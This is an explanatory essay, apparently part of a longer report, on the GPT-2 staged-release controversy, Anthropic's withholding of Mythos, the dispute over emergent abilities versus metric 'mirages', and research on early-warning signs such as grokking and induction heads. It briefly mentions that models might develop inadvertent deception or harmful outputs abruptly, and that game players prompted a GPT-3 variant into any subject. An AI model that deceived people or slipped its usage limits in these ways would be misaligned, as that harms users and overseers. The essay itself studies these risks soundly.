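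Howard estimated that anyone could train a comparable model in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that after trial and error. Withholding GPT-2 would therefore stop small organisations but not a government that wanted to influence an election, but releasing it without notice would give nobody time to prepare. Howard was sure that people would use the technology maliciously, but did not know whether OpenAI should release it.

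He was roughly right about how easily others could copy it. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had done so, and Nvidia's researchers had trained a version more than five times as large. A student in Munich decided not to publish his copy after talking to other researchers. Two recent graduates of Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it was feasible. One of them, Vanya Cohen, argued in *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2019) that secrecy did more to slow defences than to prevent copying, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for spotting their own output.

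OpenAI's results partly contradict this. Its best detector was built on a different kind of model, which cannot write text, and outperformed detectors of similar size built on GPT-2. Researchers needed examples of GPT-2's output to train such a detector, and OpenAI had published a large collection from all four sizes of the model in May. They did need the model itself to study the effects of retraining it, as the Middlebury researchers had done.

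OpenAI's defenders mostly argued that the practice was valuable whether or not GPT-2 was dangerous. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that people who one day build AI as capable as humans will need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if none exist, "you have to generate" them. The engineer Chip Huyen thought staged release achieved little for a model so easy to copy, but thought it might set a useful precedent.

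### False alarm, early alarm or precaution?

The evidence mostly points to a false alarm. Anyone has been able to download the full model since November 2019, so withholding it cannot have prevented any harm after that date. Training a comparable model also became far cheaper, and *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) put the cost at around $20. If text of that quality were enough for effective mass disinformation, almost anyone could have produced it by then.

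Clark, who had since moved to the AI company Anthropic, suggested in an essay quoted by Willison that the warning came too early. He compared it to an investor being right about what will happen but wrong about when. His view holds only if stronger models cause the kinds of harm that OpenAI described. People have tried to misuse stronger models. Choe's *SOUNDING AN AI ALARM* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. This supports OpenAI's general assumption that malicious people would want such tools, but the harms it listed in 2019 involved deceptive and abusive text. OpenAI itself may have since become less worried about disinformation. In April 2025 it stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, according to Goldman and Kahn's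 *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025).

A precaution should be judged by what people knew at the time. In February 2019 nobody had studied how readers would respond to text like GPT-2's or how well software could detect it. The delay kept researchers from using the largest models for some months, and OpenAI could end it at any time. The decision therefore looks reasonable, even if the danger turned out to be small. Preparing for swine flu in 1976 was arguably reasonable too, though far more expensive.

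In 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described GPT-2 as an example of treating systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI said this approach belonged to a time when it expected AI to reach human level in a sudden leap, and that it now expected gradual progress and preferred to learn by releasing its systems. Miles Brundage, who had helped decide how to release GPT-2 and had since left the company, objected strongly. He said that none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden leap, and that releasing the model in steps was already an example of the gradual approach. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his warning about a burden of proof under which "concerns are alarmist" unless there is overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

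Brundage was defending his own work, but the 2019 announcement supports him. It discusses misuse and publication rules and doesn't mention a sudden leap. Clark's remark about generating examples does show that OpenAI was practising for more powerful systems. Such practice makes sense even if progress is gradual, because people can foresee a danger and still be unprepared for it.

### The precedent in 2026

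Staged release did not become standard. Companies instead tested their models, added safeguards and then released them, according to The Decoder. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and commentators immediately brought up GPT-2. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* said that no major developer had withheld a model as too dangerous since GPT-2.

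Two months later Anthropic released a version with safeguards to the public. Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, took this as proof of a "scare, hype, release" routine. He pointed out that Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, all by then at Anthropic, had co-written the GPT-2 announcement. OpenAI and Anthropic both gained publicity from their warnings. But a company that sincerely held a model back until it had built safeguards would also issue a warning, attract attention and eventually release the model, so the sequence alone cannot show whether the warnings were sincere.

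People who compared the GPT-2 warning with Anthropic's warning about Mythos disagreed about which was more justified. In AbuAssar's *GPT-2* (2026), an online discussion from that June, one commenter thought caution had made more sense in 2019, when fluent machine-written text was new and nobody knew its effects, and called the Mythos warning a marketing gimmick. Another asked what a company could publish that people would accept as genuine. Evidence that outsiders can check would help. In 2019 OpenAI could offer only samples of text and a list of possible misuses, whereas The Decoder noted that Anthropic could point to specific flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

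## Emergent abilities of language models and the dispute over metrics, 2022–2026

GPT-2's score on a test of factual questions that counted only exact matches rose steeply with model size. By 2022 researchers had models more than a hundred times larger and dozens of similar results, and some of them warned that dangerous abilities might appear just as abruptly. In 2023 three researchers at Stanford replied that many of the jumps came from how people scored the models. Others soon cited their paper as reassurance about the risks of AI, a broader conclusion than its evidence supported.

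### Jumps in test scores

The standard example of an emergent ability is addition. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in several sizes, and *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compared how well these models added three-digit numbers. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%.

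Loss had fallen smoothly over the same range. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic compared this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. Loss is an average over a huge variety of text, and any one task is a tiny part of it. If one token in a million were a digit in the answer to a sum, a model that went from guessing those digits to getting nearly all of them right would lower its average loss by about 0.000002, too little to notice.

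They gave two more examples. One was the performance of DeepMind's Gopher model on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, on which guessing scores 25%. Small versions of Gopher scored under 30%, and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. The other was a family of Google models that write computer programs. The share of programs that worked hardly changed as the number of parameters grew a hundredfold, then rose from 6% to 13% with the next doubling.

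The results do not show how sharp these jumps were, because the models tested were too far apart in size. GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and Gopher had none between 7 and 280 billion, a fortyfold gap.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected many such cases and called them "emergent abilities", a term that remained in use. They plotted published scores against the computation used in training, mainly for GPT-3, Gopher, DeepMind's Chinchilla, and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. Most of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few worked examples followed by a new question. Wei and colleagues counted an ability as emergent if scores stayed close to chance up to some scale and then rose well above chance.

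Many of their cases came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by hundreds of researchers. Two team members sorted 210 tasks by hand.

| How scores changed as models grew | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Near chance, then well above it (emergent) | 67 | Unscrambling words, understanding fables |
| Rose smoothly | 58 | Simple arithmetic, converting units |
| Never beat chance | 45 | Sudoku, finding checkmate in one move |
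| Anything else, such as noisy or falling scores | 40 | Recommending films |

On 42 of the 67 emergent tasks, performance remained near chance until PaLM. Wei and colleagues found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent. They also acknowledged that "near chance" was a matter of judgement. For example, they listed a task about the periodic table as improving smoothly, although, according to Berti and colleagues, BIG-Bench's creators had identified it as a case of sudden improvement.

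Some techniques for getting better answers also worked only in large models. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering helped only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. Training to follow instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse but helped much larger ones. But the size required varied between models. Another team soon got similar instruction-following from an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while larger versions of GPT-3 and LaMDA did not, perhaps because Google had trained it on better data.

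A model's failure at one size can mislead even the people who built it. GPT-3, for example, did no better than chance at telling whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the cause might be the model's basic design or the way they had trained it. Google's largest PaLM model, which had the same general design and about eight times GPT-3's training computation, later did better than chance.

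### The warnings

Ganguli and colleagues wrote that their examples were "relatively anodyne", but that harmful abilities absent from small models might also appear in large ones and "may be difficult to anticipate". They also worried that an ability, whether or not it appeared suddenly, might go undiscovered until someone happened to enter the right prompt, because people can type anything into a language model. Players of a fantasy role-playing game that used an adapted version of GPT-3, for example, found that they could get it to discuss any subject they liked.

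Wei and colleagues wrote that risks could also emerge, including inadvertent deception and harmful content. They called the tasks that no model could yet do "prime candidates for future emergence". They cited Jacob Steinhardt, who had argued in an essay the same year that future systems would be qualitatively different. The Stanford critics later cited that essay when describing the fear that larger models might "one day, without warning, acquire undesired mastery over dangerous capabilities".

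The warning relied on an analogy with harmless abilities, since none of these researchers had shown a seriously dangerous ability appearing abruptly. The analogy was reasonable because models learn harmless and harmful abilities through the same training. The prediction about unsolved tasks has held up in at least one area, programming. In 2022, two programming tasks were among the 45 on which no model beat chance. Two years later, according to Berti and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 93.7% on a different programming test.

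### The mirage argument

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (April 2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo accepted that larger models did better, but argued that researchers' choice of metrics had made gradual progress look sudden.

Their argument starts with a smooth scaling law. Suppose that the loss per token depends on the number of parameters, *N*, as follows:

loss = (*N* / *c*)ᵅ

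Here *c* and *α* are constants, and *α* is negative, so the loss falls as the model grows. Since loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, that probability, *p*, rises smoothly towards 1. An exact-match test gives credit for an answer of *L* tokens only if all of them are right. If errors on different tokens are independent,

accuracy ≈ *p*ᴸ

A metric that counts wrong tokens behaves very differently. The average number wrong is about *L*(1 − *p*), which falls in a straight line as *p* rises. For an answer of five tokens:

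| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 removes one wrong token on average and adds 14 percentage points to the exact-match score. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 also removes one wrong token but adds 42 points.

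The effect also appears when scores are plotted against model size. If the loss per token halves each time the model grows tenfold, from 1.6 to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, the exact-match score on five tokens rises from 0.03% to 2%, 14% and 37%. The smallest model gets about one answer in 3,000 right, so on a test of a few hundred questions it would probably score zero and appear to lack the ability completely. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore blamed small tests as well as harsh metrics, and added that researchers had tested too few large models to show how scores changed between sizes.

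The same reasoning applies to GPT-3's addition. If each answer consists of three independent digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to getting 22%, 43% and 93% of the digits right. Measured this way, improvement per doubling of model size is no faster after 13 billion parameters than before. This is only a rough illustration, because many of the sums have four digits and errors are not independent, since failing to carry a one may make two digits wrong at once. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that the independence assumption was false and used the formula to explain the general shape of the curves.

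Multiplying probabilities cannot explain jumps on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter. Schaeffer and colleagues attributed those jumps to the scoring, which gives a model full credit if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise. Raising that option from 24% to 26% can therefore turn a wrong answer into a right one. This explains an abrupt change on one question, but the score on a whole benchmark would jump only if many answers changed from wrong to right at about the same model size.

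### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Scores on the longer answers showed the familiar jump when graded by exact match. When they graded the same outputs by the number of tokens that would have to change to correct the answer, the improvement looked smooth. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance on exact match. As answers got longer, accuracy fell roughly as the formula predicted.

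This is good evidence that some of the small models that scored "zero" had real ability, but weaker evidence that progress was smooth. OpenAI offered only four sizes (350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters), and the largest was 26 times the size of the next. Four points near a smooth curve cannot rule out a jump between two of them, though the earlier studies could not establish one either.

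For other models, Schaeffer and colleagues relied on published BIG-Bench results. Possible emergent abilities appeared on at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. Of the cases Wei had identified by hand, more than 92% involved exact-match or multiple-choice scoring. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results used those two metrics, since a very common metric will account for many jumps even if it does not cause them. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answered this by pointing out that BIG-Bench often scored the same task in several ways, and the jumps did not appear on the other metrics.

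Their screening formula was also strict. It divides the difference between the best and worst scores by the typical step from one model to the next. Berti and colleagues point out that scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% give a result of 8.5, far below the cutoff of 100 that they say the study used. Schaeffer and colleagues also ran a more direct check on LaMDA, whose outputs were public. The jumps in its multiple-choice scores disappeared when they rescored those tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

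Finally, they deliberately produced sudden jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported emergent abilities. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct pictures, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only pictures whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar result by giving a network credit only if it classified every handwritten character in a sequence correctly.

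Together the tests show that a harsh metric alone can make gradual improvement look abrupt, and that this probably happened in some well-known cases, but they do not show that it happened in all of them. In the paper's limitations section, the team writes that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages" and explicitly does not deny that language models can have emergent abilities. The team could not test PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla directly because those models were private.

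They also made a statistical point that has received less attention than the mathematics. With some 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families, there are about 88,000 combinations in which to look for a jump, and some jumps would probably appear by chance.

Researchers had suggested that metrics might be responsible before Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea. The creators of BIG-Bench had noticed that some jumps vanished when answers could earn partial credit. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that exact match on long answers could "disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence", and found that loss was already improving on six tasks while the ordinary scores stayed near chance. They still called the tasks emergent because they could not predict from the loss when the scores would rise.

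### Does partial credit matter?

Wei's main reply was that only the right answer matters in arithmetic, as Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) reported. Brando Miranda, one of the Stanford critics, disagreed in an AIhub interview, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024). Miranda said that a school pupil who forgets to carry a one still gets some credit, and nobody concludes that the pupil cannot do mathematics.

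The two sides of the dispute were answering different questions. Partial credit helps show whether a model is learning to add, but someone who needs the sum for an invoice wants to know whether it is correct. Berti and colleagues also object that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic. If the correct answer is 9724 and the model gives 2724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. This objection is fair when the count is used to measure skill, but weaker when it is used as an early sign that the model is improving.

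In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compared the emergence of abilities in language models to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps gradually higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply as the jumps approach one metre. Both measurements accurately describe the athlete's progress.

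Barak did not think that this made all emergence a mirage. Many useful tasks require many steps, and one mistake can ruin the result. If a model gets each of 50 steps right 90% of the time, it finishes the whole task about once in 200 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. The formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to explain away jumps therefore also predicts especially sharp jumps on long tasks. This matters for warnings about hacking, and in 2026 testers of AI models' hacking abilities reported both how many steps a model completed and whether it finished the task.

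In principle, someone could predict such a jump by measuring the success rate on each step. Barak objected that for many real tasks we do not know how to divide the work into simpler, predictable steps, especially before anyone has solved the task. We may be able to predict a model's overall loss precisely and still not know which new tasks it will be able to do. Similarly, Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the Stanford paper did not explain how to predict which metrics would show an abrupt improvement, or when, so "in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable".

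The derivation also has a gap at the start. Scaling laws describe the average loss over all text, but the formula assumes that the loss on a single task falls smoothly. As Ganguli and colleagues had explained, the average can fall smoothly even if the loss on individual tasks does not. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this assumption on GPT-3's arithmetic, but it could still fail for other tasks.

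It could fail if models learn many separate skills, starting with the most common in the training data. Each new skill would then appear quite suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly because any one skill contributes so little to it. Schaeffer and colleagues mentioned this hypothesis as an interesting possibility, and wrote that some abilities might really appear abruptly while others only seemed to.

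### Jumps that survive a change of metric

If metrics cause all the jumps, the jumps should disappear on every continuous metric. Wei and colleagues had already tried partial credit on three BIG-Bench tasks and still found jumps. Berti and colleagues cite several such cases as evidence against the mirage argument, including French-to-English translation, an example Steinhardt had also given.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks because it relies on BLEU, the usual score for translation, which is not a continuous metric. BLEU gives partial credit by comparing runs of one, two, three and four words with a human translation, but it multiplies the results, so one zero makes the whole score zero. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a perfect three-word translation can score zero because it contains no run of four words. In their simulations, BLEU changed sharply when the underlying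 error rate changed only slightly.

Du, Zeng and colleagues produced stronger evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of questions. They compared scores with each model's loss rather than its size, because a small model trained on a lot of data can outperform a larger one trained on less. Models with the same loss got about the same scores whatever their size.

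On eight of the 12 sets, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese equivalent, and English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems), models did no better than chance until their loss dropped to about 2.2, and then began to improve. For MMLU and its Chinese equivalent, Du and colleagues also used a continuous measure, the probability that the model gave to the correct option. It too stayed at chance level until loss reached the same threshold.

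The Brier score improved before the threshold, as one would expect from the mirage argument. But Du and colleagues showed that a model's score can improve without the model learning any answers. Suppose a model knows nothing about a question with four options, but gives 70% to one of them at random and 10% to each of the others. Its average Brier score is 1.02, where lower is better. If it learns only to be less confident and gives every option 25%, its score improves to 0.75. Du and colleagues' models had not beaten 0.75 before the threshold.

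This weakens Schaeffer and colleagues' result with LaMDA, since a model's Brier score can improve smoothly while the model merely becomes less overconfident. Wei and colleagues had seen signs of this in LaMDA. On three multiple-choice tasks, the model's loss fell for wrong answers as well as right ones, and the two losses diverged only at the model size where accuracy rose.

Du and colleagues found that performance began to improve once loss fell below 2.2, but it then climbed gradually rather than leaping to high scores. This pattern fits neither the smooth rise expected under the mirage argument nor the sudden jump in the popular picture of emergence. The threshold is still a serious problem for anyone trying to anticipate an ability. A developer whose models had all stopped at a loss of 2.3 would see scores flat at 25%, with no sign that the next model would do better.

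This finding also has limits. The value of 2.2 applies only to Du and colleagues' data and way of dividing text into tokens. They did not try continuous metrics on the mathematical problems, and they said larger models would not necessarily have further thresholds.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Lu and colleagues questioned the jumps on different grounds in 2023. They suspected that many supposedly separate abilities were all in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. According to Berti and colleagues, Lu's team tested GPT-3 and three other families of models on 22 tasks without examples. On all but two tasks, the models did little better than chance and showed no emergent abilities. One exception tested knowledge of Hinduism, which depends on memory, and the other tested the grammar of nonsense words.

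Lu and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed separate reasoning abilities. If they were right, people had less reason to expect a long series of unrelated surprises, because they could track the growth of one general ability, in-context learning. But in-context learning itself improves with scale, so this explanation attributes many jumps to another ability that larger models have. It also gives little reassurance about misuse, because anyone can put examples in a prompt.

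Berti and colleagues doubt that Lu and colleagues' result still applies to newer models. They note that OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% on a set of graduate-level science questions, higher than human experts. A high score does not by itself show how a model reached its answers, but Lu and colleagues tested only models that are now far behind the best.

### How people received the mirage paper

Ten days after the preprint appeared, Stanford's institute for AI (HAI) published *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article whose headline answered the question in the paper's title. It began with the fear that making a model bigger might unleash something unpredictable and malevolent, and mentioned a recent open letter that called for a pause in AI development partly for this reason. The article said that, according to the new paper, "we can perhaps put that particular concern about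 AI to bed". Under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable", it told readers not to worry about stumbling onto such a system.

Rylan Schaeffer, the paper's lead author, contributed to this impression. He omitted the paper's qualifications when he told Stanford HAI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". He also said that if artificial general intelligence did emerge, "we should be able to see it coming".

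The experiments do not support that last claim. They covered arithmetic, some BIG-Bench tasks and small image networks, and showed that particular performance curves looked smoother when the models were scored differently after training. To predict a dangerous ability, someone would have to think of it beforehand, find a continuous measure that tracks it, test smaller models, and extrapolate correctly. The paper does recommend continuous metrics for forecasting. But even if an ability improves smoothly with scale, there is little time to respond if developers scale up quickly.

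In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, members of the Austin ML Journal Club noted that Vice's headline about the paper of the same name called the supposed abilities "scary". They thought such language made it easy for discussion to drift towards machine sentience and existential risk, which had little to do with the paper.

In December 2023 the paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, praised its analysis of multistep tasks to Quanta Magazine but said "we can't say that all of these jumps are a mirage", because some jumps remained with continuous metrics or single-step answers. Sanmi Koyejo, the paper's senior author, told the magazine that strong claims of emergence had "as much to do with" measurement as with what the models were doing, which is a more moderate claim than the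 Stanford headline and easier to defend.

When AIhub asked what people should take from the work, Miranda talked mostly about choosing metrics carefully. He also hoped the work would make people more sceptical of exaggerated results, a caution that also applies to exaggerated accounts of his own paper.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

People still summarize the evidence in opposite ways. McKenzie wrote that Wei and colleagues had made the comparison with phase transitions "concrete and rigorous", and noted that their paper had more than 5,500 citations. But in its slides *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), the ReFORM Reading Group at Stanford asks "Is this real?" about emergent abilities and gives the Stanford paper's answer as "no".

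Berti and colleagues mostly side with those who think some jumps are real. Besides Du and colleagues' work, they rely on a 2025 experiment by Gu and colleagues, who mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and tested how well models learned the facts in them. Learning began abruptly at a certain model size, and also at a certain proportion of biographies in the mixture. The jumps appeared in the loss itself, so an all-or-nothing metric could not have caused them.

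In 2026 Rosie Zhao and colleagues suggested that a real jump in ability could result from a gradual change in the odds of learning a task. They trained the same small models hundreds of times from different random starting points. Near the critical size, some runs learned the task and others failed, with few in between, and the chance of success rose smoothly with size. If that chance goes from 40% to 60%, the most common outcome changes from failure to success. A company that trains only one very large model sees a single outcome, so it could be surprised even if it knew the odds. Berti and colleagues report that Zhao's team still found the split between successes and failures when it used a continuous metric.

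Sun and Wang (2025), by contrast, analysed the scores of more than 5,700 publicly available models and found no sharp transition with size on any of 12 benchmarks. This is useful evidence that such transitions are not common, but it cannot exclude them in any one family of models. If Du and colleagues are right that thresholds depend on loss, models trained on different data would cross them at different sizes, and combining thousands of models would make sudden jumps look gradual.

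A single verdict on emergent abilities is unlikely to be right. Zhilin Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, distinguishes jumps that a metric creates, steep but continuous changes that get sharper as models grow, and cases where a model forms a new internal mechanism. He recommends trying a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompt and removing its worked examples before calling a jump emergent. He also recommends looking inside the model for quantities that start to change before the score does. Researchers have found such quantities in some small networks.

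## Experiments that look for advance signs of a jump

For anyone deciding whether to heed a warning, whether a jump can be foreseen matters more than whether it is strictly discontinuous. Measuring the damping on the Millennium Bridge would have given a warning while the deck still seemed steady. Since 2022 researchers have looked for a similar sign in neural networks, called a progress measure, which is a quantity inside the network that changes gradually before the behaviour changes abruptly. Others have tried to predict from small models what larger ones will do.

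### Grokking

The best-understood jump happens in very small networks that learn arithmetic. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a network of about 400,000 parameters to fill in tables of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Their main experiments used 97 numbers. Each number was represented as an arbitrary symbol, so the network started with no information about their order, such as that 5 comes after 4.

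In one run, Power and colleagues trained the network on half of a division table and tested it on the other half. Within 1,000 training steps it got nearly all the training questions right, but it had only memorised them. It showed very little sign that it could answer the test questions until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. They called this delayed improvement "grokking", a science-fiction word for understanding something deeply.

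A continuous metric would have given no warning, because the network's loss on the unseen questions rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, almost the whole plateau. A low score also could not show whether a jump was coming. On one more complicated formula, *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, the network never did more than memorise in the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, examined the internal workings of such a network to see what it had learned. The network added numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 50 = 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. Its accuracy on the rest stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100%.

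The finished network added by rotation. It represented each number as an angle, like the position of a clock hand, and combined the two angles using the standard formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. It then scored every possible answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* with waves of the form

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113)

A wave of this kind reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. One wave is not enough, because some wrong answer always scores 0.998. The network therefore added five waves, with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which reinforce one another at the right answer and tend to cancel elsewhere. When Nanda and colleagues deleted these five frequencies, the network did no better than chance, but deleting all the others slightly improved its performance.

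*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a transition from rote memorisation to "principled understanding". The network also comes closer than most language models to passing the Santa Fe researchers' test for emergence, because a compact internal mechanism accounts for its behaviour.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the mechanism, they could look for it at earlier points in training, using two progress measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when it can use only the five key frequencies, and it falls as the rotation method improves. Excluded loss is the network's loss on the training questions when it cannot use those frequencies, and it rises as the network stops relying on memory.

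| Passes through the data | Inside the network | Performance on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | It memorises the training sums | Poor |
| 1,400–9,400 | The rotation method forms gradually | Still poor |
| 9,400–14,000 | The memorised answers fade away | Improves suddenly |

The jump came last because of weight decay, a training rule that constantly shrinks the parameters. Rotation needs smaller parameters than memorising thousands of answers, so once the rotation method worked, weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with it.

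In principle, the progress measures gave 8,000 passes of warning. But Nanda and colleagues knew which five of the 56 possible frequencies to watch only because they had studied the finished network. The sum of the squared parameters also fell during the plateau and could have been calculated without that knowledge, but it does not show what a network is learning. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they could not predict when the jump would happen. Their analysis had taken a lot of manual work, and their measures applied only to small networks doing one task.

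A later theory of grokking did make successful predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, credits Varma and colleagues with explaining grokking as a competition between circuits that memorise and circuits that generalise. The theory predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the rule goes back to memorising, and experiments confirmed the prediction.

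In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking outside arithmetic, in networks that learned from images, language and molecules, and also found ways to remove it from arithmetic. So whether a network groks depends partly on how researchers set up the training. Language models train on far more data than these networks and usually see each piece only a few times. Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that numerical results from grokking carry over to language models.

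### Induction heads

Language models go through at least one abrupt change early in training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied attention heads, the parts of a network that let it use earlier words when predicting the next one. Some heads work in pairs. Suppose a text has mentioned "Van Jacobson" and the word "Van" appears again. The first head has recorded, for each word, which word came before it. The second, called an induction head, uses these records to find "Jacobson" and makes it more probable as the next word. The same rule applies to any pair of words, so it works even on names that were not in the training data.

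The team measured how much a model learns from its context by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. In models with at least two layers, the advantage of the later token grew sharply as induction heads formed. According to Barez and colleagues, this happened roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training. The overall loss curve showed only a small bump.

The team also built part of the mechanism into the design of some networks. One-layer models, which normally cannot form induction heads, could then learn from context, and deeper models learned to do so earlier than usual. This is good evidence that induction heads cause the improvement in small models, but Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlational evidence for large ones.

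They saw a possible lesson for safety, since dangerous behaviour might also appear abruptly during training. This jump is now easy to predict because it happened in every model with more than one layer that they studied, but a developer who had never seen it would have had no precedent on which to base a prediction.

A sharp change can come from parts that change gradually. Barez and colleagues describe experiments by Singh and colleagues (2024), who found that in a simplified setting many attention heads slowly developed induction-like behaviour. The heads' contributions were mostly additive, and their combined effect produced the abrupt improvement. Someone looking for a single component that switches on might find none and wrongly conclude that nothing was about to change.

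### Jumps that the loss curve hides

Induction heads produce a bump in the loss curve when they form, but some other transitions don't show up there. Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), whose work Barez and colleagues summarise, tracked a model's loss on individual training examples and grouped together the examples whose loss changed in similar ways. The groups corresponded to concepts that the model had learned abruptly, without any unusual change in its average loss at the time.

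Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a transition in a model with only 3.6 million parameters, which they trained on Shakespeare one character at a time. They tracked the average length of the words it wrote and how many were real words. Early in training, its output changed from fragments to coherent words, but this change wasn't visible in the loss curve.

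Part of that effect may come from the scoring, since a single wrong letter makes a word incorrect. Hong and Hong also saw the change in statistical measures that they considered free of such cutoffs. But one very small model is weak evidence about language models in general.

### The problem of hindsight

Some studies of language models have found internal changes that preceded changes in behaviour. In one that Barez and colleagues cite, a model formed attention patterns that follow grammatical structure before its score on a grammar test improved, and suppressing the patterns delayed the improvement. In another, circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau, after which the model quickly got better at recalling them.

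But the November 2026 survey reports that nearly all evidence of this kind is retrospective. Researchers train a network, study the finished mechanism, devise a measure that tracks it, and then apply that measure to copies of the network saved during training.

Researchers who look for warning signs after a jump can easily find false ones. Suppose they can calculate 200 quantities inside a network, and each has a 5% chance of shifting shortly before the jump by coincidence. About ten will seem to have predicted it. Nanda and colleagues had much better grounds for choosing their measures because they understood the mechanism, but they too had to study the finished network to know what to measure.

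These studies also tend to start with networks known to have made a jump, so they provide little evidence about false alarms. Clarke and Eddy had the same problem when they looked for common features in warnings that had come true. If a progress measure also rises in networks that never gain a new ability, anyone relying on it will often raise false alarms.

In a convincing test, researchers would choose the measure and the alarm level before training new networks, including some that might never jump. They would then count the correct warnings, missed jumps and false alarms. Barez and colleagues say that early-warning signals need to predict outcomes in advance to count as reliable.

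Researchers have made more progress in forecasting rare behaviour from a finished model. Barez and colleagues report that Jones and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each query in a small sample was to produce a harmful response. Jones and colleagues could then extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities to the risk across as many as 1,000 times more queries. This method helps anticipate surprises that can occur without any change in the model. A response that occurs once in a million queries has a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests, but a service that handles 100 million queries a day would produce it about 100 times daily.

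### Predicting what a larger model will do

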